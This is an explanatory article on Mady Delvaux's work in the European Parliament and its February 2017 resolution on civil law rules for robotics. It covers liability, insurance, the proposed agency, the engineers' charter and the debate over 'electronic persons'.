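# Mady Delvaux and the European Parliament's 2017 Civil Law Rules on Robotics

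## Mady Delvaux, the Legal Affairs Committee and the law on robot accidents before 2016

The European Parliament adopted a resolution called *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on civil liability for robots, which would set out who must compensate whom when a robot causes damage. It also asked the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics, a register of advanced robots and a code of ethics for engineers. Lawyers still cite the resolution, mainly for one line in a list of options for study, which suggests that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law. The resolution also matters as an early attempt to bring AI under EU-wide rules, seven years before the EU passed its AI Act.

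Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg MEP who drafted the Civil Law Rules on Robotics, had no technical background. She studied classical literature, worked as a teacher and entered government in 1989 as a state secretary. She was minister for transport, communications and social security from 1994 to 1999, and minister of education from 2004 to 2013. She sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019 with the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group. She told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, "I am not a scientist", but added that new technologies fascinated her.

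Delvaux turned to robot law within months of her election. At a workshop in autumn 2014 she learned of RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project whose members had just published guidelines on regulating robotics. She later called its results the cornerstone of Parliament's work. Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar in Pisa who studies liability for robots, had spoken to Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee that September. According to the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), his appearance started the debate that led MEPs to create a working group. The school was promoting its own researcher, but the dates fit Delvaux's account.

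### How Parliament asks for a law

In nearly every field, only the European Commission may propose EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) then amend and pass or reject. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), Parliament can request a proposal by a majority of all its members, which in 2017 meant 376 out of 751. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons, as Parliament pointed out in its press release on Delvaux's report. Such a request, called a legislative initiative, does not change anyone's legal rights, so the vote on the report left robot owners' liability for accidents as it was.

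A parliamentary committee assigns each file to one of its members, the rapporteur, who writes the first draft, works through the amendments and guides the text to a vote of the full Parliament. Other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file and negotiate the wording. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists five shadows for Delvaux's report and six other committees that gave opinions on it. The text put to the vote therefore included compromises with others as well as her own ideas.

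The file belonged to the Legal Affairs Committee, known as JURI, because accident compensation is a matter of private law. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament, lists the committee's remit as civil and commercial law, company law, intellectual property, and ethical questions about new technologies. Delvaux told Weng that the word "civil" in the title also meant that military robots were excluded.

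Liability posed a separate difficulty because each member state has its own law on accidents and the EU has no general power to rewrite it. The committee relied on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to align national laws for the sake of the single market. It argued that member states had begun to write different rules for robots, and that these differences would hinder a technology that crosses borders. It wanted the Commission to propose a directive, a type of EU law that sets a required result and leaves each country to write it into its own statutes.

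### The working group of 2015

JURI set up its working group on 20 January 2015, mainly to prepare civil law rules on robotics and AI. Delvaux chaired it, and its members were MEPs from JURI and from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. *Civil law rules on robotics* (Manko, 2017), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts ten meetings between May 2015 and September 2016, with advice from stakeholders, scientists and lawyers. The last was on 27 September 2016, according to the European Parliament's page for the *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. By then Delvaux's draft was almost four months old, and other committees were already responding to it.

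Delvaux's plans were broad at first. In an interview that EuropaWire (2015) carried in April 2015, she said the group would cover industrial robots, vacuum cleaners, intelligent fridges, surgical robots, drones, cars and artificial intelligence, one type at a time. "Androids are our last concern", she said. Her reasons for new law included liability, technical standards, personal data and hacking. She argued that the EU's existing directive on machinery covered speed and some technical parameters but not a machine's intelligence. She also had an industrial motive. She said the United States, China, Korea and Japan had ambitious programmes, and that without a European legal framework "our market will be invaded by robots from outside". The committee decided only later to begin with civil liability.

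JURI also held a public hearing on 21 April 2016 with four outside speakers, which EU Reporter covered in *Rise of the robots*. Paweł Kwiatkowski, from a Warsaw law firm, said that civil law does not recognise the robot, and saw a problem once algorithms become complex enough to raise the question of whether a robot can express an intention. Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, warned that new developments might come sooner than people thought. Niel Bowerman of Oxford University feared that some advances in AI would destabilise countries that adapt badly. Bertolini made the most concrete request, for a European robotics agency that would develop technical standards so that research could turn into an industry. Delvaux also called for an agency, with a wider role than Bertolini had proposed, in her draft of 31 May, the European Parliament's *Draft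 Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016).

The committee then commissioned a critical study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois, who finished it in October 2016. The European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the draft programme for a workshop with national parliaments that month, scheduled her to comment on the text right after Delvaux presented it.

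### Who paid when a robot hurt someone

Some EU laws already applied to robots in 2016. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* lists the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive among them. These directives set safety rules for what a maker may sell, but victims' compensation after an accident depended partly on national law and partly on other EU law.

National law provided for fault liability, which requires the victim to show that somebody's wrongful or careless conduct caused the harm. It also provided for some strict liability, which requires the victim to prove only damage and causation, so even a careful defendant can be liable. Countries differ a good deal in how widely they apply strict liability. Many confine it to particular dangers, while French courts can hold the keeper of almost any thing liable for the harm it does.

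The EU introduced product liability rules in a directive of 1985, for which it adopted a replacement in 2024. The 1985 directive makes the producer pay for damage caused by a defective product. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Lawyers call this strict liability because the victim does not have to show that the producer was careless, but the need to prove a defect makes it much less strict than the name suggests. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The producer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market or, in most countries, that the science of the time could not have revealed it.

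Suppose a care home buys a robot to carry meal trays, and the robot's software adjusts its routes and speed with experience. For three months there are no accidents. People in one corridor always step out of the way, so the robot gradually stops slowing down there. Then a visitor on crutches doesn't move in time, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her hip.

She can easily prove the damage, and witnesses saw the robot hit her, but proving who is liable is harder. If she sues the care home for fault, the home will reply that its staff followed the manual and had no warning of a problem. If she sues the producer, she has to show a defect in a machine that slowed down correctly when it left the factory. The producer will reply that the dangerous behaviour came from three months in that corridor. To answer, she needs an expert who can examine the robot's records and software, and the producer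 may be the only one who has them.

JURI's members had cases like this in mind when they wrote that "the traditional rules will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions. They thought those rules would not identify who has to pay. Fault liability applies only to people who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and the members argued that no one could foresee the behaviour of a robot that learns from its own experience.

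The visitor's claim against the producer is stronger than the committee made it look. The committee wrote that the 1985 directive covers only "manufacturing defects". Read literally, that is too narrow, because a bad design or a missing warning can also make a product less safe than people may expect. Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, thought the directive could apply where the producer had told the customer too little about the dangers, or where the robot's safety systems were deficient. She added that some of the damage from robots' new abilities might itself count as a defect. So rather than focus on the corridor, the visitor's lawyer would argue that nobody should sell a tray robot whose behaviour can change so that it no longer slows down near people. The visitor would still need her expert, and the producer would still have its defences, but a court could hear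 this case and she might win.

Her claim against the care home depends on what the staff did and which country the home is in. If staff had seen near misses and done nothing, that is ordinary fault. If the home is in France, she may not need to show fault at all. The committee conceded in the European Parliament report that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Delvaux's draft had given two examples: a robot that the law classes as a dangerous object, and one that falls under product liability. I find it hard to reconcile that concession with the unqualified claim, two paragraphs later, that the old rules would not be enough.

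Other victims of the same robot had simpler routes to compensation. If it had run into a member of the kitchen staff, Nevejans would treat the case as an accident at work, which most countries cover through a separate insurance scheme. If it had wrecked the care home's own equipment, the home could have claimed under its contract with the seller. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had better protection still, since motor insurance is compulsory across the EU and a fund covers accidents involving uninsured vehicles. The insurer still pays only where national law makes somebody liable. Parliament's transport committee said in its opinion to JURI that where a driver must keep watching the road, the driver stays responsible and the old rules fit, but that the rules need adjusting where nobody has to watch.

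The hardest case in Nevejans's study is a self-learning robot that a series of shops hire one after another, for advertising or product demonstrations. Each shop teaches it something, so when it hurts a customer, it may be impossible to tell whose teaching was to blame. She proposed a new rule that the firm that hires out the robot should be liable unless the evidence points to someone else. Her proposal suggests that the existing rules gave no clear answer.

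The committee's phrase "will not suffice" was therefore too sweeping, though partly right. The people at real risk of going uncompensated were bystanders hurt away from the road and the workplace, by behaviour a robot had learned after its sale, in countries without strict liability for the robot's keeper. Even they usually had someone to sue, but they might lack proof. It is unclear how many such people there were. The committee cited no court case in which a victim had gone uncompensated, and its claim is best read as a forecast about robots that were only starting to leave the factory.

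### What it means to be a person in law

Delvaux also concluded in her draft that, as robots become more autonomous, the law needs rules on how a machine can itself be responsible, partly or entirely, for what it does. Nevejans agreed that learning robots would make the causes of accidents harder to trace, but she rejected machine responsibility outright. She wanted only humans to be liable, with insurance to back them.

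To be responsible, a machine would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it simply because they are human, and the law also gives it to companies. If a company runs the care home, the company owns the robot, signs the contract with its maker and employs the staff. The visitor with the broken hip sues the company, and her compensation comes from its bank account or its insurer. If that money runs out, she normally cannot touch the shareholders' savings.

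This requires a company to have property from which it can pay and people who sign, decide and appear in court on its behalf, but not to think or feel anything. Nevejans emphasized the people, arguing that a company's personality is a legal fiction and that the company is an empty shell without a human being behind it. The tray robot had no property and nobody to speak for it. In the law of 2016 it was a thing, like the trolley it had replaced, and only a human being or a company could be made to pay for the broken hip.

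## What Parliament proposed, from the May 2016 draft to the February 2017 vote

In her draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), Delvaux proposed strict liability as the general rule for damage from robots. She wanted people like the visitor with the broken hip to have much less to prove. The Legal Affairs Committee spent the next seven months rewriting her text, and Parltrack lists 926 amendments to the file. The committee adopted its version on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament made further cuts and adopted the result on 16 February.

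The committee removed most of Delvaux's firm wording on liability. The plenary made few further changes to that part and mainly cut passages about jobs and money.

| Proposal | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to evaluate strict liability or risk management | Same as committee |
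| EU agency | Create one | Consider designating one | Same as committee |
| "Black box" in advanced robots | Not proposed | Proposed | Same as committee |
| Company disclosure of robot use | Proposed | Dropped | Absent |
| Tax on robots' work | Not proposed | Examine the idea | Dropped |
| Basic income | Member states to consider it seriously | Open a debate that includes it | Dropped |
| Collective claims by consumers | Not proposed | Option for study | Dropped |

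All three versions concern "smart robots", which have a physical body, gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, and adapt their behaviour to their surroundings. They may also learn from experience, but the definition does not require this. A program with no body is therefore not a smart robot, but MEPs referred in the annex to the liability "of robots and of artificial intelligence", which left it unclear whether the new rules would cover, for example, a faulty diagnosis program.

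### Who should pay

Under the rule in Delvaux's draft, the visitor would have had to show only that the robot hit her and that this broke her hip, without finding a defect in its software. Delvaux did not specify whom the visitor should sue. In one of the recitals, which give the reasons for a text, she suggested starting from whoever is best placed to insure, and in her paragraph on insurance she pointed to the producer.

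The committee deleted the rule and the suggestion in the recital. It asked the Commission to evaluate whether to apply strict liability or a "risk management approach", which places liability on whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects. Under the second approach, a judge in the tray robot case would ask who could have stopped the robot from speeding past people. The producer could have fixed a top speed for corridors, and the care home could have kept the robot out of that corridor during visiting hours. The visitor might well face two defendants who each blame the other, and she would again need an expert.

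A law could combine strict liability, which concerns what a victim has to prove, with risk management, which concerns whom she can sue, but MEPs treated them as alternatives. Parliament left the choice to the Commission and so dropped Delvaux's clearest request.

Delvaux had also proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", while the responsibility of its "teacher" would grow with the length of its education. Under her proposal, if the tray robot had taught itself most of what it did, the producer and the care home would have owed the visitor less, and the visitor would have needed to get the rest of the money elsewhere. The committee removed that reduction. In its version, which the plenary kept, the trainer's responsibility grows with both the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, and "at least at the present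 stage" a human must be responsible, not a robot.

That rule is better for victims, but it fits the tray robot badly. The robot learned to keep up its speed because people stepped out of its way, not because anyone trained it to. The committee had kept Delvaux's warning not to confuse trained skills with skills a robot picks up by itself. Yet Parliament insisted on a responsible human without explaining how to identify one in such a case.

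### Insurance, the fund and the register

Compulsory insurance was meant to ensure that money would be available once a court had found somebody liable. Delvaux modelled it on car insurance, but a car policy covers drivers' mistakes, so she suggested that producers should insure the robots they make. The committee preferred a scheme that took account of everyone in the chain who might be liable and applied only to the kinds of robot that needed it.

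How firmly Parliament wanted compulsory insurance is unclear. In the body of the resolution, it is "a possible solution" and one of several options for the Commission to study. In the annex, which lists what the new law should contain, MEPs wrote that a compulsory scheme "should be established" and still suggested placing the duty on the producer.

A compensation fund would pay if nobody had insured the robot. Delvaux's draft also let the fund make investments, receive donations and take in payments for the robot's services. The committee deleted these functions but left the words "not only" before the fund's basic purpose, although the clause no longer mentions a second one.

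MEPs left open whether to have one fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category. A single fund might be simpler to run, but makers of low-risk robots such as vacuum cleaners would help pay for accidents involving delivery robots. Parliament also left the Commission to consider whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on sale, or throughout its life.

An EU register would link each robot to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could use its registration number to find out who had contributed to the fund and what limit applied to claims for property damage.

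That limit came from Delvaux's draft, which offered the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user limited liability if the robot had a compensation fund. Victims could then claim for property damage only up to the amount in the fund, but claims for other kinds of damage, such as injury, would not be limited.

Suppose a robot forklift knocks over a rack in a shared warehouse, destroying €300,000 worth of a furniture dealer's stock and injuring a delivery driver, who claims €200,000. The forklift's fund holds €100,000. Under the draft, the dealer can recover at most €100,000 of his loss, but the driver can claim the full €200,000. If the dealer's claim empties the fund, the driver has to be paid by an insurer or by whoever is liable, and Delvaux did not specify which. She also did not explain what happens to the dealer if the driver draws on the fund first.

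The committee shortened the clause, and Parliament adopted the shorter version. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could have limited liability if they paid into a compensation fund, "as well as if they jointly take out insurance". The shorter version omits the amount of the limit and the exception for injuries. If a single €100,000 limit covered everything, the dealer and the driver would share it and recover only a fifth of their losses.

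Parliament probably did not intend that. The clause on the register still mentions limits only for property damage. In another paragraph, MEPs wrote that the law should not restrict compensation for other damage "on the sole grounds" that a non-human agent caused it. But the forklift's owner could reply that his liability was limited on a different ground, his payment into the fund. It is also unclear whether joint insurance is a second way to earn the limit or a second condition for it. Parliament did not need finished legal wording for options in an impact assessment, but the Commission would have had to rebuild the idea almost from scratch.

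### An agency and a black box

In her draft, Delvaux called for a European agency for robotics and AI, staffed by regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. The agency would advise public authorities, monitor how people used robots, identify good standards, recommend new rules and report to Parliament every year. Delvaux did not ask for it to have powers to license robots or fine companies. She wanted it to have a "proper budget", yet wrote that her proposals would have no financial implications.

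The committee changed that second statement to ask the Commission only "to consider the designation" of an agency, which could mean giving the work to an existing body. It also weakened the plan for registration. Delvaux wanted the agency to run an EU-wide register of advanced robots. The final text limited the register to categories where it is "relevant and necessary", and said the agency could run it if there was one.

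The committee's main addition was more useful to accident victims. It wanted advanced robots to have a "black box" that records every transaction the machine carries out, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions". Delvaux had already asked for access to a robot's source code after an accident, and the committee added input data and construction details. Better access to the producer's records would help the care-home visitor under any of the liability rules.

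A robot's sensor readings and motor actions are fairly easy to record. Its logic is much harder to record if the robot learns, because its behaviour then depends on many adjusted numerical values rather than on written rules. Parliament also wanted it always to be possible to put an AI system's computations into a form humans can understand, which engineers could not promise for many learning systems in 2017.

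### The Charter on Robotics

Delvaux attached a Charter on Robotics to her draft, and most of it reached the final resolution unchanged. Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit helped write the charter, which consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and separate "licences" for designers and users. The Commission was to take the charter's principles into account whenever it proposed laws on robots.

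The engineers' code is voluntary. Its four main principles come from medical ethics: robots should act in people's best interests, robots should not harm people, people should be able to make free, informed decisions about dealing with robots, and the benefits should be fairly distributed. The code also has a more technical principle, reversibility, which means users should be able to undo a robot's last action or series of actions. This makes sense when a robot has put a box on the wrong shelf, but it would not have helped the visitor in the corridor.

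The second code is for the committees that review research involving people. These committees should be independent of the research and include men and women, a range of disciplines and at least one ethics specialist. If researchers conduct a study unethically, the committee should consider withdrawing its approval.

The licences are lists of instructions and permissions, and nobody would have to apply for one. Designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" and make it possible to trace and reconstruct a robot's decisions. People who interact with a robot should be able to tell that it is one. Before testing a robot in a real environment, designers should get a positive opinion from an ethics committee. Users may use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", but they must not turn it into a weapon or use it to collect personal information without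 explicit consent.

The charter has no penalties and no inspectors. A legislator could turn some of its instructions to designers into binding requirements, such as including a kill switch and making a robot's decisions traceable, but the duty in the users' licence to respect "human frailty" is too vague for that.

### What MEPs cut, and when

Delvaux's draft warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare for this, it could threaten their ability to control their own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". The committee report kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". It dropped the warning about control and survival but added a demand that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times.

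JURI also cut two of Delvaux's proposals concerning business. The first would have had companies disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots in place of staff, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. The second asked the Commission for criteria to decide when works produced by computers or robots could have copyright. The industry committee had warned in its opinion against new intellectual property rights in this field.

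The draft contained no tax on robots, though the company figures Delvaux wanted for taxation and social security would have helped a government design one. The committee raised the idea when it expanded Delvaux's recital about robots taking over human work. Its addition suggested examining a tax on the work robots perform, or a fee for using them, to support and retrain people who lose their jobs. The plenary deleted the whole recital. It also removed another of the committee's additions, an option to let consumers claim compensation from manufacturers collectively.

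Parliament weakened and then dropped Delvaux's proposal on basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Her draft invited all member states to consider it seriously. The committee asked for a debate on employment, tax and social systems, "including the possible introduction of a general basic income". In the plenary, the Liberals and the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, requested a separate vote on the half of the paragraph that mentioned basic income. The Polish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), shows where they divided it. The final resolution includes the first half, on studying what robots might do to social security, but not the half on basic income.

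### The debate and the vote

MEPs had debated the report the evening before, on 15 February. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), has each speech in its original language. Delvaux began by stressing that robots are not human and that she wanted to support Europe's robotics industry. She no longer insisted on a particular liability rule and told MEPs that what mattered was that victims received compensation. She spent more of her speech on work, saying that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. She asked for a rational debate on basic income and ways to finance it.

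Michał Boni of the EPP, who had drafted the civil liberties committee's opinion, preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. He thought it too early for strong regulation or new taxes and wanted to rely on existing laws and a code of conduct, though he agreed that work on liability should continue. Jiří Pospíšil, also of the EPP, objected that basic income had nothing to do with civil law, the report's stated subject. Guillaume Balas, a French Socialist, answered critics of the idea by pointing out that the text only called for reflection and did not oblige anyone to introduce anything.

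Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal and later her country's prime minister, made the strongest case against Delvaux's original liability rule. She argued that people could not be active and empowered users of robots if the law shifted all responsibility onto machines or manufacturers when something went wrong. This worry is reasonable for an owner who misuses a robot, but it applies less to bystanders like the visitor, who never chose to use one. Kallas also predicted that a robot tax would drive engineers out of Europe.

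Dita Charanzová, a Czech Liberal, wanted legislators to focus more on existing robots and to reject a new agency. She told MEPs that robotics could add more than €1 trillion to the European economy by 2025. Her committee's opinion gives a similar figure, €1.25 trillion, but for the digital transformation of manufacturing as a whole, so she probably overstated robots' contribution.

Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative who had followed the file for his group, claimed that neither insurers nor the robot industry would support such an early initiative, and that consumers would end up paying for the insurance. He did not name any company or association, and no one from the industry spoke in the chamber.

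Several speakers attacked the option of electronic personhood, but it survived the vote. Carlos Moedas, speaking for the Commission, did not promise a law. In her closing speech, Delvaux said she was surprised that a parliament would refuse to discuss ideas already in books.

Delvaux said she was pleased with the plenary's decision in a statement with Parliament's press release, which EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) carried. But on Twitter she was bitter, and blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) described her text as spoiled by amendments. The amendments did spoil the passages on work that she had defended in the debate, but the plenary left the proposals on liability, insurance and the charter almost unchanged.

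Sources give two different results for the vote. According to the European Parliament (2017) press release from that afternoon, 396 MEPs voted for the resolution and 123 against, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe printed the same numbers. The summary in Parliament's procedure database, which Parltrack repeats, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The minutes list 28 roll-call votes on the report, and only the last was on the resolution as a whole. The first count is safer to use for that vote, since the press office and a news agency both published it within a day as the final result. The second may belong to one of the other 27 roll calls, but this is a guess. Either count was enough for a request under Article 225, which needed 376 votes, though 396 passed that threshold by only 20.

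## Electronic personhood: the clause, the 2018 open letter and the replies

In paragraph 59 of the resolution, Parliament listed six options for the Commission to examine in its impact assessment, the study of likely effects that comes before a proposed law. The first five concern insurance, compensation funds, limited liability and the register. In the sixth, paragraph 59(f), Parliament suggested creating a legal status for robots "in the long run" that would make at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply wherever a robot makes autonomous decisions or deals independently with other people.

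Delvaux's draft went further than the adopted clause. In the version that Nevejans analysed for the committee, robots would be electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", and paying for damage was only one of the obligations. By the final vote, MEPs had removed the rights, kept only the obligation to pay for damage, and added the qualifiers "in the long run" and "possibly".

Even that reduced version fits awkwardly with the rest of the text. MEPs left electronic persons out of the annex, which sets out what the directive should contain. They insisted that for now a human must be responsible, and in the preamble to their code for engineers they treated "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". They also wanted a law for developments foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, yet the options they listed for it included a status for "the long run".

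Parliament had only asked the Commission to study an idea, but some of the press oversimplified this. International Finance reported that Parliament had passed a resolution "to grant legal rights" to the most sophisticated robots, and Gizmodo wrote of "a proposed EU law". Similar stories had followed Delvaux's draft in 2016. The Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) corrected them, pointing out that the text was a draft report and that any decision was years away.

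### Where the idea came from

Lawyers had been discussing legal personhood for software since the early 1990s. *Bridging the accountability gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2009) reviewed the debate for an EU-funded research project on digital identity. The "accountability gap" comes from a 2007 German dissertation by Andreas Matthias, who used it to mean a growing class of accidents in which nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does.

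Koops and his co-authors were thinking about contracts at least as much as injuries. In one of their examples, a program that shops for its user has a bug and buys a camera outside the set price range. Either the sale is void because nobody intended it, or the user has to pay and then try to recover the money from the programmer or seller. They thought courts could manage for now by treating the program as the user's tool. A user who wanted to limit the risk could also set up a company and have the program act for the company.

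For less predictable programs, they suggested limited personhood at a later stage. A public register would identify each program. The program would be strictly liable for its contracts and accidents, though not for crimes, and would pay from insurance and a small commission on each transaction. Full personhood, with rights, would make sense only for a machine that had become self-conscious. *New (Id)entities and the Law* (Koops and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2008), an earlier report from the same project, had concluded that even limited personhood would not yet solve much.

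Paragraph 59 has nearly the same parts: a register, insurance, money tied to the robot and perhaps a legal status later. That doesn't prove Delvaux borrowed them from this article. The name has a closer precedent in a green paper from euRobotics, a European coordination project. According to Planète Robots (2015), the green paper considered creating an "electronic personality" to remove legal obstacles. The University of Würzburg's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013) records that legal researchers in Germany had helped develop proposals for that paper.

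The plan suits a trading program better than it suits most robots, because a program that earns commission can build up its own money. A robot that carries meal trays earns nothing, so somebody else has to put money in its account.

### What the visitor would recover

Suppose the tray robot is an electronic person and the care home has put €100,000 into its account. The visitor's injuries are permanent, and her losses come to €500,000. The law shields the home from her claim. She sues the robot, wins, collects €100,000 and bears the other €400,000 herself.

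The table compares this with other rules, on the assumption that the care home could pay €300,000 from its own assets and that any compulsory insurance covers up to €1 million.

| Rule | Who pays | She recovers | She bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, and she cannot prove fault | Nobody | €0 | €500,000 |
| Robot is an electronic person, home is shielded | Robot's account | €100,000 | €400,000 |
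| Home is strictly liable, no insurance | Care home | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Home is strictly liable, compulsory insurance | Insurer | €500,000 | €0 |
| Robot is an electronic person, same insurance | Insurer | €500,000 | €0 |

Legal personhood for an uninsured robot helps a victim only if nobody would otherwise pay. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist MEP, supported personhood with that situation in mind, saying on the day of the vote that the status could help compensate victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed" (European Parliament, 2017). But strict liability for the robot's owner also covers that situation and gives the victim more compensation. If insurance is compulsory, the victim recovers everything, whether the policy covers the robot's liability or its owner's.

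The visitor's €400,000 loss results from limiting the home's liability, which paragraph 59(f) doesn't do. MEPs put limited liability in a separate option, for people who pay into a fund. A legislator could make the robot a person and also keep the home strictly liable, in which case the visitor would collect €400,000 from the robot and the home together. The robot's account would then work as a compulsory deposit, which a law can require without making the robot a person.

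Personhood would help more with contracts than with accidents like the visitor's, where the victim has no chance to check the robot's funds before it hits her. MEPs argued in the resolution that machines which choose their counterparts and negotiate terms "make the traditional rules inapplicable". If such a machine were a person, a supplier could look it up in the register, see how much money backed it and refuse to deal if the sum was too small.

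### Nevejans's study and the 2018 letter

Nevejans had already made much of the case against electronic persons in her 2016 study. She argued that if a human acts for the robot, as directors act for a company, then the robot's legal personality is an elaborate way of reaching that human. If nobody does, a machine with no will of its own has to take part in legal life by itself, which she considered impossible then and probably for a long time after.

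She also asked what the draft's "specific rights" would mean in practice. A robot might refuse to cross dangerous ground, a farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might want a salary before it looked after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would buy such machines. About three months after she finished her study, the committee adopted a text without the phrase, though it is unclear whether the study was the reason.

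In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI. Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots, so she wrote an open letter against the idea. Nevejans (2018), in *AI and Robotics*, asked colleagues to sign it and said that more than 100 people already had. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April, while RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), from Utrecht University, dates it to March. She may have written it in March and sent it in April.

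The letter reached the press on 11 April, when *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog. They included computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists, health professionals and heads of companies. The best known included Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The signatories addressed the letter to the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, and others (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*).

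The signatories favoured European rules on robots and wanted those rules to put the protection of users and bystanders first, but they objected to paragraph 59(f). Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quotes their verdict that an electronic person would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

### Did Parliament overrate robots?

The signatories first disputed the premise behind the clause, that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. They attributed this premise to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", and to science fiction and sensational press announcements. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who had not signed, told Gizmodo that she did not see why unpredictable behaviour was a new problem. She pointed out that a cat makes its own decisions and we do not hold it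 legally responsible.

Matthias's argument is the best reply, because it doesn't depend on whether proof is impossible. As Koops and colleagues summarise it, the makers and users of learning machines have less and less to do with what the machines do, until it becomes absurd to hold them accountable. This is a good objection to blaming them, but a weaker one to strict liability, which usually falls on people because they chose to keep something risky and benefit from it. The care home, unlike the visitor, chose to use the tray robot.

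The clause is also vague. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". The Utrecht scholar who wrote the RENFORCE post, and who signed the letter after a seminar there, doubted that anyone could apply this definition. By that test, one could argue that even the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, takes decisions. And no robot is free of outside influence, since somebody has to build it. Nevejans had made a similar point in 2016, noting that autonomous robots decide on the basis of external stimuli.

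Koops and colleagues had admitted that the line between an ordinary automatic program and one that adapts itself might have to be arbitrary. That would matter a great deal if an owner's protection from claims depended on where it was drawn. In *The legal issues of robotics*, a response to the resolution published by Robohub, Bertolini, the Pisa lawyer who had advised the committee, argued that robots have so little in common that different classes need different rules. The category "most sophisticated" could include both a surgical assistant and a warehouse vehicle, and a judge could not use it to assess the dangers of either.

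At the Utrecht seminar, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the competence to give robots legal personality. Article 114, on which Parliament relied, might one day serve as a basis, but he thought an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve.

### A human, a company or a trust

The signatories then rejected three existing models for the new status. If the status were modelled on that of a human being, they wrote, "the robot would then hold human rights", including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. They thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

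Parliament had not proposed giving robots human rights, though the open letter's signatories were perhaps right that doing so would violate human rights. MEPs had removed the reference to "specific rights" more than a year earlier. Koops and colleagues pointed out that the law already gives limited personhood to associations, funds and even ships, none of which can claim the full range of human rights. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that it was circular to object that human rights for robots would violate human rights, and that future robots might be enough like humans to deserve them. Paragraph 59(f), however, was about paying for damage, not the moral standing Hughes was discussing.

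The company is a more natural model, and Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, defended it to Delcker. She argued that once machines are fully autonomous, holding the manufacturer or the owner liable will no longer work, and that the EU should give robots some sort of personality "like companies have". The signatories answered that a robot, unlike a company, has no human beings behind it "to represent and direct it".

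A legislator could get round that by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative. Matthias thought machines might even manage bank accounts and take out insurance for themselves. The signatories' objection is therefore not decisive, but Nevejans's question about what purpose electronic personhood would serve remains. An owner who wants to keep a robot's risks separate from the rest of the business can already set up a company to own it. That company has directors, accounts and an address for legal papers, so it is hard to see what giving the robot its own legal personality would add.

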